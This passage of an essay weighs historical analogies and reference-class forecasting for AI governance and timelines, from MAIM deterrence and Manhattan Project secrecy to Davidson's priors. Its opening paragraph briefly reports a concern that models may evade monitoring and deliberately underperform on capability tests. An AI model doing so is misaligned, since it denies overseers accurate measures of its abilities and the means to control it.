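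Finally, Kaplan objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. He would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. These properties are closer to what people fear but harder to measure, and a model that can evade monitoring might also deliberately do badly on a test.

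Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that independent auditors check how each company uses its computing power. In their example, a company uses 64 percent of it to make models more capable. They roughly estimate that capping that share at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. Of these proposals, theirs is the closest to the IAEA's method, because it starts with a physical quantity. But auditors would still have to decide whether an experiment was meant to make a model safer or more capable, and many experiments do both.

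No inspectorate checks compliance with any of these measures. In September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up one of its terms as "police yourselves". The IAEA's authority comes from agreements that governments have signed, yet Iran has kept IAEA inspectors out of bombed sites for more than a year.

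### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would let a rival use AI to gain lasting dominance. The threatened power would spy on the rival's AI project, then sabotage it, and as a last resort attack its data centres. Since every government can expect this response, none should try to gain such dominance. They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, and think it already exists.

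The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each side can survive a nuclear attack with enough weapons to destroy the attacker. But a government following that doctrine retaliates after an unmistakable attack, whereas under MAIM it must act before any harm has occurred, based on a judgment about how far a research project has progressed. The closer nuclear precedent is the bombing of Iraqi, Syrian and Iranian nuclear sites, which has had mixed results. Israel destroyed a reactor in Iraq in 1981, and Iraq responded by secretly expanding its weapons programme.

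Nuclear deterrence becomes more stable when both sides protect their weapons, for example in submarines, because neither then needs to fire first. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by contrast, works only while AI projects remain easy to damage, yet any government that fears sabotage has good reason to bury, disperse or hide its data centres.

Critics made several of these points within weeks. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation doubted that governments would know when to strike or could do lasting damage, and worried that the threat itself could make a crisis more dangerous. The forecaster Peter Wildeford argued that AI has no line as clear as a missile launch. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the idea could be repaired, but only if governments set the line well before AI could take over AI research and could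 monitor each other well enough to know when someone had crossed it.

Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja defended the idea later in 2025. They replied that a threat can deter without being certain, and that large AI projects are hard to hide from foreign spies because they have many employees and enormous data centres. They also argued that the alternatives were worse. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments tell each other what would provoke sabotage, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

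The reply about spies is fairly strong for projects that need the biggest data centres. It is weaker if the decisive advance is a better algorithm, which a small team could discover and test on modest hardware. The claim that other options are worse is a reason to study MAIM but doesn't show that it would be stable. A reader might accept, without relying on nuclear history, that governments will be tempted to sabotage each other's AI projects, and still give little weight to the suggestion that this will keep the peace as mutual assured destruction is supposed to have done.

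### Secrecy and long leads

Some plans for safe AI depend on one laboratory or country staying well ahead. Aschenbrenner, for instance, hopes the leader could use part of its lead to make powerful systems safe. The history of the atomic bomb contains two warnings about such plans, one about keeping results secret and one about spies.

Szilard began asking physicists to withhold their work on fission in early 1939. Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris did not, and that April his group published evidence that each fission released several neutrons, enough to make a chain reaction plausible. German physicists alerted their government within days. American scientists organised a wider system of voluntary secrecy in 1940. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin.

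Katja Grace studied the campaign in 2015 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and judged that Szilard's success was limited or ambiguous at best. According to Hatz, she thought his efforts probably contributed to later censorship and made physicists more aware of what their research could lead to. Anyone who wants AI researchers to withhold dangerous results faces the same difficulty Szilard did, since one researcher who refuses, as Joliot-Curie did, can undo everyone else's restraint. There are also far more AI researchers now than fission physicists in 1939.

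Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, examined Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project in a 2022 study. The project had wartime security and an isolated laboratory at Los Alamos, but Soviet agents obtained its main ideas, including the design of the plutonium bomb. Ord concluded that AI developers should not put off safety research until just before they build a very powerful system. Even with security as good as that at Los Alamos, he expected ideas to leak and rivals to stay close behind, leaving the leader hardly any time for that research.

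Although the American bomb design leaked quickly, the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until August 1949, four years after the United States. Its scientists first had to find uranium and build a reactor to make plutonium, and the scarcity of this material preserved the American lead. An AI developer might keep its lead in the same way if rivals learned its methods but lacked the chips to use them. Stolen weights would be far worse for the developer, because they are more like a finished bomb than a blueprint. A rival with enough hardware could run the model the same day.

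A plan that relies on a long lead depends more on scarce chips and well-guarded weights than on secret ideas. Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe argue secrecy can also damage decision-making inside an organisation and the trust that rivals need in order to cooperate. Ord's advice to start safety research early avoids these problems. It would be sensible even if he were wrong about spies, because a lead can also disappear when a rival makes the same discovery independently.

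## Choosing which past technologies to compare

Someone who compares AI with nuclear weapons has to explain why they chose nuclear weapons rather than antibiotics or the telephone, even if they get the history, the cause and the transfer right. This is the problem of selection, the fourth link. Counting a whole class of past cases still requires choosing the class, though that choice is harder to notice.

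### One event, many base rates

The Victorian logician John Venn gave an example of how statistics about two classes can conflict when a person belongs to both. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. If John Smith is an Englishman with tuberculosis, his doctor could use the first statistic to advise against Madeira and the second to recommend it, even though both are correct.

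Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Many consider it fatal to frequentism, the theory that a probability is the frequency of an outcome within some class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that most rival theories have the same problem. Calling a probability of 10 percent a personal degree of belief does not easily avoid it. If any number is as good as any other, it is unclear why anyone should act on it, and a theory of which numbers are reasonable has to specify which class to consult.

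Hájek's solution treats every probability as relative to some condition, so Smith has one chance of benefiting given that he is English and another given that he is consumptive, and there is no further fact about his real chance. But Smith still has to decide whether to sail, and Hájek conceded that this practical side of the problem remains.

The usual advice is to use the narrowest class with reliable figures, which for Smith would be English consumptives. This works badly for AI because the narrowest class, machines that can do nearly all human work, has no past members, while classes with hundreds of members, such as inventions in general, mostly contain things that hardly resemble AI.

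### Reference class tennis

In October 2005 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about how to choose past cases for comparison. They were on an email list for futurists, discussing an article by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo on why people plan too optimistically. Kahneman had once joined a team that expected to write a high-school course on judgment in about two years but took eight. After the team made its estimate, a member who knew of similar teams recalled that about 40 percent of them had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years.

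Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, thought this lesson did not extend to AI. The course writers belonged to an obvious reference class, and one of them already knew the figures. Someone who has to invent a reference class after posing the question tends to invent one that gives the expected answer, and then to remember the examples that fit. Yudkowsky described this as choosing analogies and dressing them up in "statistical lingerie".

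Hanson had suggested putting AI in the class of predicted events that their forecasters described as unlike anything before. Researchers could count how many of those events happened and how long they took. If he was right, calling AI unprecedented would not exempt it from the outside view, because such claims have a track record too. Yudkowsky asked why Hanson had not chosen predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, replied that people nearly always think their own case is special, and that their detailed reasoning is usually so poor that a rough comparison with other cases beats it.

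Neither man offered a count, and one would be hard to make because somebody would have to decide which forecasters really meant that nothing was similar, and because spectacular successes and failures are easier to find than forgotten predictions. Writing down the rule for choosing forecasters before searching would reduce the bias that worried Yudkowsky. Even then, a low success rate would be only a starting point, because the class would include both engineers and prophets.

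The dispute resumed on the forum LessWrong. A contributor called taw argued that belief in a "singularity", an abrupt transformation driven by AI, belonged with all past beliefs that a new world was coming, none of which had come true. Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, described what follows such a move as "reference class tennis", in which each player returns a class that suits his own forecast:

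| Player | Class for AI | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| taw | Beliefs that a new world is coming | Nothing much will happen |
| Hanson | The arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry | The whole economy will grow much faster |
| Yudkowsky, to make the point | The origin of life and the start of human design | Anyone who extrapolates will be far too cautious |

Whatever happens, people will be able to say afterwards that AI resembled the class that gave the right answer.

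Yudkowsky also tried to explain why the outside view works when it does. In one experiment, people who described detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who simply gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. A student who has repeatedly planned to hand in work ten days early, but has handed it in one day early each time, will probably hand in the next assignment one day early too. The outside view works here because there are many past cases, they differ from the new case no more than they differ from one another, and similar forces are at work in all of them.

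Hanson's class partly passes this test, since AI may differ from farming no more than farming differs from the first animal brains. But it does so because its members are very different from one another, so different that researchers measured brain size in one case, population in others and economic output in the last. Four cases this different cannot show much about a fifth. A forecaster therefore needs past cases with fairly similar outcomes, as well as a new case that belongs among them.

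In a reply under the post, Hanson denied trying to end the discussion, since he had spent years engaging with Yudkowsky's arguments. He thought outside and inside views differ in degree, with outside views relying more on surface features whose value is widely known and inside views relying more on deeper concepts and longer chains of inference. He wanted to see the track record of concepts like "intelligence" and "self-improving" before relying on them. Yudkowsky proposed listing the past events without labels and asking how much they implied about AI. He thought the invention of agriculture would then seem to imply very little.

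I would expect both checks to weaken most arguments about AI, including Yudkowsky's.

In 2010 nobody had observed a machine improving itself in the way he described, so that concept had no track record at all.

### What counts as an outside view

By 2021, people who forecast AI were using "outside view" to mean much more than counting past cases. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, collected examples from hundreds of conversations. People used the term for extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, correcting a guess for bias, and distrusting an idea because it sounded like science fiction. His lists of outside views and inside views both included the same well-known model of AI timelines. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class.

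He complained that these habits got their prestige from a method that had earned it. Experiments support asking how long similar projects took, but they do not support rejecting an idea because it sounds strange. He recommended that people stop saying "outside view" and instead name what they were doing, such as "reference class forecasting", "trend extrapolation" or "deference". He kept "analogy" as a separate term for comparisons with fewer cases and looser similarities.

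A reviewer on the same forum agreed with much of this but opposed a permanent ban. The reviewer pointed out that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", and nobody proposes giving up those words. Avoiding a word was supposed to be a temporary exercise to remind people why they wanted the concept. The reviewer had also seen the slogan make conversations worse. Kokotajlo called the reviewer's milder version very sensible but stood by his own, and suggested polling the community to find out whether people had taken the ban too far.

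The reviewer is probably right about the term "outside view", since people need some way to distinguish evidence from patterns and evidence from mechanisms. For historical precedents, though, Kokotajlo's distinction between an analogy and a reference class is more useful. Someone who cites the printing press and the atomic bomb has offered two analogies, not a base rate, even if they call them an outside view.

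### Counting sudden jumps

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, tried to count how often a technology improves so suddenly that no one could have predicted it from past trends. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) covers 38 trends, including the height of buildings, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the power of explosives.

For each trend, the researchers extended past progress and measured how many years early a new record came. Suppose a measure had been rising by 2 units a year, stood at 600, and reached 800 five years later. It gained 200 units, or 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, in 5 years, so the record came 95 years early. The researchers called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record fell well outside any plausible continuation.

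*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes ten events that caused large, robust jumps, starting with the pyramid of Djoser in about 2650 BC. The others include the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, nuclear weapons and the intercontinental missile. Of the 38 trends studied, 12 (32 percent) contained at least one such jump.

That figure comes from trends the researchers chose because they seemed likely to contain jumps, so it is not a base rate for technology in general. Grace describes it as at best an upper bound. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere later made a rougher survey of 50 technologies that he expected to be closer to a random sample. He found big jumps in between 4 and 12 of them, or 8 to 24 percent. He judged the cases differently, so the two results are not strictly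 comparable, but one would expect a lower figure from a less selective list.

Even with a fixed list of technologies, how common sudden jumps look depends on whether they are measured against time or against total progress. The chance of a large, robust jump was about 0.1 percent per trend per year, or roughly 1 percent per decade, but such jumps accounted for about 14 percent of all the progress in an average trend. The yearly figure makes a sudden jump in AI look very unlikely in the next decade. A forecaster who expects unusually fast AI progress in that time has reason to prefer the figure based on progress.

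How far ahead of its time a technology appears also depends on what is measured and which trend is assumed. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per kilogram, but they did not clearly make explosions cheaper. The first Atlantic telegraph cable was about 2,000 years ahead in speed for a 140-character message, but a ship would have carried a text of more than 1,400 words faster. The steamship *Great Eastern* was some 400 years ahead if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if they were following a curve that rises to infinity in a finite time.

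Grace acknowledged that much of the data was unreliable and the method involved many judgments, but she would have been surprised if more work had added or removed more than three of the ten events. She noticed that jumps tended to coincide with a lasting change in the speed of progress. In 14 of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, a jump happened at the same time as such a change. If that pattern is real, a jump is a warning of more fast progress to come, but she thought somebody should check the pattern before relying on it.

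The study's two AI trends, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and image-recognition results from 2010 to 2012, contained no jump of more than ten years' worth of progress. Both end before the large language models that now dominate the field, so they are no evidence about whether recent progress has been smooth. The rest of the study is still a useful record of how older technologies improved.

### Sixty-four years without success

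In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) uses reference classes to estimate when someone will build AGI, which he defines as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a person. He imagines a forecaster isolated since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field of AI. Each year this forecaster learns how much effort has gone into AI and whether AGI exists yet, but nothing about how close it is.

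He began with the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for someone who knows nothing about a process except its past results. After n failures and no successes, the rule gives the next attempt a chance of

1/(n + 2)

With one attempt a year from 1956 to 2020, n is 64 and the chance of success in the next year is 1/66. The chance of failing for 16 more years is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or about 80 percent. The rule therefore gave about a 20 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

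Davidson rejected this answer, because the same rule would have given a forecaster in 1956 a 50 percent chance of AGI in the first year and 91 percent within ten. People who start ambitious research projects know better than that. He replaced the rule with a more general one,

1/(N + n/v)

where 1/N is the chance of success in the first year and v determines how fast failures reduce it. Laplace's rule is the special case in which N is 2 and v is 1. Davidson kept v at 1 but preferred an N of about 300. Sixty-four failures then lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 4 percent. A long record of failure is weak evidence if nobody should have expected quick success.

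The result therefore depends mainly on N, and he used four reference classes to choose it. The last two forecasts in this table apply his formula to his estimates of N:

| Reference class | Chance in the first year | Chance of AGI by 2036 | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/3000 to 1/50 | 0.5 to 12% | Most informative |
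| Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 9% | Weakly informative |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 8% | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | About 6% | Least informative |

Mathematical conjectures had the best data, but Davidson doubted that solving one was much like building AGI. For the reference class he trusted most, he used data on 11 scientific and technological achievements, with a median completion time of 75 years. All 11 were successes, so the list omitted fields that had failed to reach their goals, and he could correct for this only by judgment.

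Treating each year as one attempt was also a choice. If each attempt is instead a fixed percentage increase in the computing power used for AI, far more attempts fall between 2020 and 2036, and his central estimate rises from 4 to 15 percent. After weighting several versions and allowing a 10 percent initial chance that AGI was impossible, he settled on 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave between 1 and 18 percent by 2036.

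More recent forecasts give much earlier dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted by language models and revised by researchers, found that central estimates from prediction markets and models based on computing power now fall in the 2030s. Some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years. A large survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than a survey the year before. These forecasts define AGI differently, but the report found that estimates had moved in the same direction under every definition.

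Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close AGI was and expected readers to add it, so this does not show that he made a mistake. Raising 8 percent to 50 percent requires evidence about 11.5 times as probable if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. Someone who quoted his 8 percent in late 2026 without adjusting it would ignore nearly six years of progress. His report is still a good example of how much a forecast can depend on the choice of reference class.

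### Perry's ships and Japan's guns

Case selection also affects the claim that nobody can slow AI down. Dafoe gave this claim a theoretical basis in his 2015 article *On Technological Determinism*. He accepted that historians who study a single invention closely are right to find people making choices. But he argued that over centuries, societies that adopt effective technologies tend to defeat or outgrow those that do not, so competition narrows the range of choices that survive.

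Dafoe now works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind. *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*, a 2025 podcast interview, opens with the host's summary of his view that technology "merely opens doors" but military and economic competition "pushes us through". The first half is almost exactly what Lynn White wrote about the stirrup. The second half adds a reason why societies go through the door, which White's account lacked.

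The introduction uses the American commodore Matthew Perry's arrival in Japan in 1853 as its example. In its account, Japan had limited its technology for centuries, Perry's steam warships seemed magical to the Japanese, and the United States forced the country to open to trade. Within 15 years Japan had begun a desperate effort to catch up. The outline is right, but "magical" is an exaggeration, because Japanese officials had followed Britain's defeat of China a decade earlier and the Dutch had warned them in 1852 that Perry was coming.

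Other writers use Japan as evidence that restraint can work. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, a professor of English, described how Japanese craftsmen copied Portuguese firearms after 1543 and armies soon used them in huge numbers. In his account, the Tokugawa shoguns then restricted gunmaking, and the warrior class went back to the sword for more than two centuries.

Historians of Japan have disputed much of this. David Howell and others have shown that guns remained common in the countryside, where farmers used them against wild boar and deer. The shoguns did control production, but the country was also at peace for most of the period, so its armies needed few new weapons. Japan did not give up the gun, and its government may have had little reason to want more of them. The shoguns also faced no serious rival at home and little threat from abroad, unlike AI companies and great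 powers today.

Perrin's case and Perry's arrival are parts of the same story, which writers end at different dates. In 1840, Japan would have counted as a country that limited military technology for two centuries and kept its independence, but by 1860 it would have counted as one that suffered for doing so. Which date matters for AI depends on the goal. Two centuries would be far more time than most advocates of slowing AI have asked for, but the example gives little support to anyone who wants a permanent ban.

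To test whether competition punishes restraint, one would also need countries that adopted new technology and did badly, and countries that held back and did well:

| | Did well | Did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | Japan after 1868 | Egypt, which built modern factories and an army from the 1810s but fell under British occupation in 1882 |
| Held back | Sweden, which gave up its nuclear weapons programme | Japan in 1853 |

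The argument from Perry uses only the two Japanese cases. The other two do not refute Dafoe, who describes a tendency rather than a law. But a fair estimate of the tendency's strength would have to count all four kinds of case.

### Technologies that people held back

In a well-known but failed attempt to restrict a weapon, the Second Lateran Council of 1139 condemned the use of crossbows and bows against Christians. European armies kept using both, and Richard I of England, who employed crossbowmen, died of a crossbow wound in 1199. Some commentators think the council meant to forbid shooting at people for a wager, in which case the ban is not a precedent for arms control. Even on the usual reading, it shows only that a ban on a useful weapon can fail when the authority behind it has no means of checking compliance or enforcing it.

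Researchers have more recently searched for successes. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives three that the group has investigated, with rough estimates of what people gave up:

| Technology | Estimated value given up | Main reason |
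|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the necessary experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Accidents, and local opposition that became national |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives during Covid-19 | Ethics boards get blamed for harm to volunteers but not for delay |

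The group also lists candidates it has not investigated, including human genetic engineering, genetically modified crops in some countries and several kinds of weapon. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has compiled about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need analysis.

These lists have the opposite bias from a history of great inventions, since the compilers were looking for restraint. The number of cases also depends on how strictly they define restraint. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, includes actors who merely "showed hesitation or caution", which would let in many more cases than requiring them to forgo the technology. Some of the listed technologies may not have been tempting. AI Impacts lists airships, for example, but if aeroplanes were better, giving up airships took no restraint.

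The three cases studied are evidence that societies can forgo large benefits for decades. But none of the societies that held back faced a rival that would use the technology to defeat them. A country that cooled the climate would share the benefit with everyone else, and a country that closed its nuclear power stations could burn gas or coal. Dafoe's argument predicts restraint in such cases about as well as his critics' arguments do. States' decisions not to build nuclear or biological weapons are a better test of his argument, because the military incentive to build them was strong.

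### The cases nobody recorded

Both sides overlook technologies that people stopped early. These are harder to find because a project that a committee refused to fund may leave only minutes in an archive, while an invention that spreads leaves factories and museums, and historians write about it. Suppose that, of 100 tempting technologies, 70 spread and people stopped the other 30. If historians wrote about 60 that spread and only 3 that were stopped, a reader would find that about 95 percent had spread, when the true figure was 70 percent.

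Comparisons with past technologies also leave out restraints that nobody tried. According to an essay on technological restraint in Verfassungsblog, a forum for legal scholars, proposals to contain advanced AI have received little attention, often because people assume that military and economic competition would defeat them. If that belief discourages people from trying, the resulting lack of successes will seem to confirm it even if it is false.

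Restraint can also end after a study is finished. Governments could still take up geoengineering, and several countries have reconsidered nuclear power. A list of technologies that people have resisted so far will therefore overstate how many they will resist for good. In a related argument about AI, Dafoe points out that researchers had the main ideas behind neural networks long before computers were cheap enough to make them useful. Once computing was cheap, so many people could experiment that somebody was bound to find out what worked. This suggests that missing one discovery would not have delayed AI for long, but it doesn't show what would happen if governments limited computing power.

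Because of these gaps, nobody has a fair list of attempts at restraint, so nobody can say how often it succeeds. A forecaster who thinks AI cannot be slowed therefore has to argue from how strong the present competition is and how many people can take part in it, not from a supposedly unbroken record of failed restraint.

The stage at which people act may matter more than the overall rate. Jeffrey Heninger, who investigated the three AI Impacts cases, argues in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that regulation can prevent innovation much more easily than proliferation. Inventing something takes capital, skilled people and a supportive legal system, and countries that ignore international rules rarely have all of these. Copying is easier because the design already exists and is known to work. His argument is more convincing for AI systems that need enormous data centres than for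 methods a small team could discover. It also means that governments would have to act before a capability existed, when they could only guess at its value and dangers.

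## How well forecasts from historical analogy have done

Researchers have tested analogy-based forecasts about labour disputes, railways and foreign politics, usually over short periods. Hardly anyone has tested such forecasts about the long-run effects of a new technology, but a few are now old enough to compare with what happened.

### Disputes, railways and foreign politics

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, disguised eight real conflicts and asked experts to predict the decisions people had made in them. In one, Iraq and Syria were close to war over the water of the Euphrates. In another, Dutch artists had occupied a museum to demand government support. Each description came with a short list of possible decisions, so random guesses would have been right about 28 percent of the time.

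An earlier version of the paper, Green (2004), *Structured analogies in forecasting*, sets out the procedure. Each expert lists as many similar past situations as they can, rates how similar each one is, and matches its outcome to one of the possible decisions in the new case. An administrator then derives the forecast, for instance by using the outcome of the situation the expert rated most similar. This gives the expert less chance to explain away an unwelcome precedent when the forecast is made.

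Experts who simply gave their opinion were right 32 percent of the time, and experts who followed the procedure were right 46 percent of the time. Accuracy rose to 60 percent among those who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Letting experts work together did not make their forecasts more accurate.

The 60 percent figure is weaker evidence for the method than it looks, because the researchers could not assign experience at random, and people who can recall several close cases may know more about conflicts in general. The gap between 32 and 46 percent is better evidence for the procedure itself, though experts who used it were still wrong more often than right.

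Experts' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In related work by the same researchers, experts were right in 28 percent of the 68 forecasts they made with high confidence and 41 percent of the 35 they made with low confidence, according to INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*. These samples are too small to show that confidence makes forecasts worse, but they suggest that an official's certainty that a dispute will go the way of an earlier one is no reason to trust the forecast more.

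Green and Armstrong later applied structured analogies to global warming. They looked for past alarms that resembled the one over climate change and reported that all of them had proved false. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2013), in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, liked the general approach but found the execution "disturbingly flawed". A search for past alarms can easily be biased. When a warning proves right, as the warning about the ozone layer did, people tend to remember it as a discovery rather than an alarm. Anyone who looks for alarms will therefore mostly find mistakes, and a structured comparison of those cases can't correct the bias.

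Large building projects suit the outside view better, because many have been finished and their costs are usually on record. In 2002 the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and two colleagues compared the estimated and final costs of 258 transport projects. Nearly nine in ten went over budget. The average overrun was about 45 percent for rail, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 20 percent for roads.

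Flyvbjerg turned such records into a method called reference class forecasting. The planner calculates

budget = estimate × (1 + u)

where u is an overrun that only an acceptable share of similar projects exceeded. In guidance he helped to write for the British government in 2004, half of the rail projects had overrun by more than 40 percent and a fifth by more than 57 percent. A planner willing to accept a one in five chance of going over budget therefore adds 57 percent.

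An early use of the method was for a proposed tram line in Edinburgh, where adding the 57 percent raised the basic estimate from £255 million to £400 million. The city spent £776 million on a single line that combined parts of two planned routes and stopped short of its intended end. The forecast and the final cost are for different routes, but the reference class adjustment seems to have moved the estimate in the right direction, though not nearly far enough.

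One bad result does not refute a method that allows for a one in five chance of failure. In 2016 Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke found that reference class forecasting predicted both the cost and time of real projects better than two standard techniques. The evidence for its use in budgeting is harder to interpret, because contractors who know that a budget is larger may find ways to spend the extra money.

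The largest body of evidence comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reviews the results of the winning team, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. Thousands of volunteers answered hundreds of questions, mostly about political events between a month and a year away. The organisers scored each forecast by the Brier score,

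B = Σ (pₖ − oₖ)²

where pₖ is the probability the forecaster gave to answer k, and oₖ is 1 for the answer that proved right and 0 for the others. Lower is better. Someone who always says 80 percent on yes-or-no questions, and is right 80 percent of the time, averages 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 1.28, or 0.32. That was a middling score in the tournament. The best forecaster in the second year scored 0.14.

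The team randomly assigned some volunteers to about an hour of training in base rates, averaging, statistical models and common biases. Trained volunteers were more accurate than the others in all four years, by roughly 6 to 11 percent. The team later asked trained volunteers to tag their explanations with the principles they had used. Only the use of comparison classes was associated with significantly better forecasts.

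The experiment shows that the course as a whole worked, but not which part of it did. Forecasters chose their own tags, so the result for comparison classes is only a correlation, and they may have used comparison classes more often on easier questions. Still, the result is consistent with an interview in which a superforecaster, one of the top 2 percent of forecasters in the project, told Kokotajlo that reference classes were perhaps the most important part of the training.

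Tetlock advised starting from the outside view and then adjusting for the details of the case. In his earlier tournament, from 1987 to 2003, simple extrapolations of past trends beat all the human experts. The Good Judgment results suggest that people can do better than those experts did, but not that they should ignore base rates when a situation feels new. In geopolitics, averages have usually remained useful despite frequent claims that the world is changing too fast for them to help.

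Forecasting AI several decades ahead is a very different task. Green and Armstrong gave their experts a list of possible decisions, one of which was bound to be right. Flyvbjerg had hundreds of finished projects. Tetlock's volunteers found out within a year whether they had been right, and could learn from it. AI strategists have a few dissimilar precedents, disagree over which ones belong in the reference class, and may wait decades for the outcome. Kokotajlo notes that political events are somewhat predictable up to two years ahead but much less so at five, ten or twenty. He still recommends using the outside view far more than comes naturally, because the habits that worked on one kind of political question worked on others too. That is a reason to start with past cases, but it doesn't show how much error to expect over thirty years.

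### Korea and Dien Bien Phu

Experiments test what happens when people follow a procedure, but officials usually don't follow one. The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied what they do instead in his 1992 book *Analogies at War*, which examines President Lyndon Johnson's 1965 decisions to begin sustained bombing of North Vietnam and to send large numbers of American troops to fight in the South.

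Many of Johnson's advisers compared Vietnam to Korea, where the United States had stopped a communist invasion in 1950. Some cited Munich, where Britain and France had given in to Hitler in 1938. George Ball, an under-secretary of state who opposed escalation, instead cited Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces had defeated the French in 1954.

Khong argues that such comparisons helped officials to define the problem, judge what was at stake and estimate which policies would work. The Korean comparison implied that North Vietnam was an outside aggressor, that much depended on stopping it, and that American troops could do so. It also suggested that China might intervene, as it had in Korea when American forces approached its border. Khong thinks this explains, as general anti-communism does not, why Johnson chose to fight but rejected the heaviest bombing and other steps that might have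 brought China in.

In a memorandum of October 1964, Ball challenged the comparison with Korea, pointing out that the United States had fought there with a United Nations mandate, for a stable government, against an army that had openly crossed a border. South Vietnam offered none of these advantages. In June 1965 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, gave Johnson a memorandum listing differences between the American position and the French one. Officials therefore looked hard for differences from the French precedent, which they disliked, but made much less of the differences from the Korean one, which they favoured. Khong draws on psychology to argue that people tend to choose an analogy because it comes easily to mind and superficially resembles the new case, and then to discount evidence against it.

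The main alternative explanation is that officials decided on other grounds and used history to persuade people. Khong's best reply is that they used the same comparisons in private meetings, where they had less need of slogans, and that the Korean precedent matches the particular option Johnson chose. These two facts make it likely that analogies influenced the decision. They do not show how often analogies mislead officials, because Khong picked a decision already famous for having gone badly. Ball's choice of precedent also looks wiser now than it could have in 1965, when nobody knew how the war would end.

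### From the printing press to the internet

In *The Information Age and the Printing Press* (1998), James Dewar, a researcher at RAND, made a forecast that depends openly on one precedent. He argued that printing had been the first true one-to-many medium and that networked computers were the first true many-to-many medium. He accepted Elizabeth Eisenstein's view that print had helped cause the Reformation and the Scientific Revolution, and he expected networks to have similarly deep effects. He called his argument "speculation of the highest order" and said it was the product of four weeks' work.

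Nearly three decades later, most of his claims can be given at least a rough mark:

| Forecast or advice | Main basis | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| About 50% of American households will have computers by 2010 | Technology trends | Much too low: about 77% had one |
| About 30% will be connected to the network by 2010 | Technology trends | Much too low: about 71% were online |
| E-mail, discussion groups and file transfers will still be popular in 2010 | Uses in the 1990s | Right |
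| Richer and college-educated households will be more likely to have computers and use the network | Ownership in the 1990s | Right |
| Copyright will not work on networked computers | Print, and an essay by John Perry Barlow | Wrong |
| Changes will be as dramatic as those that followed print | Print | Undecided |
| Unintended consequences will dominate | Print | Probably right, but vague |
| The full effects will take decades to see | Print | Right so far, but hard to refute |
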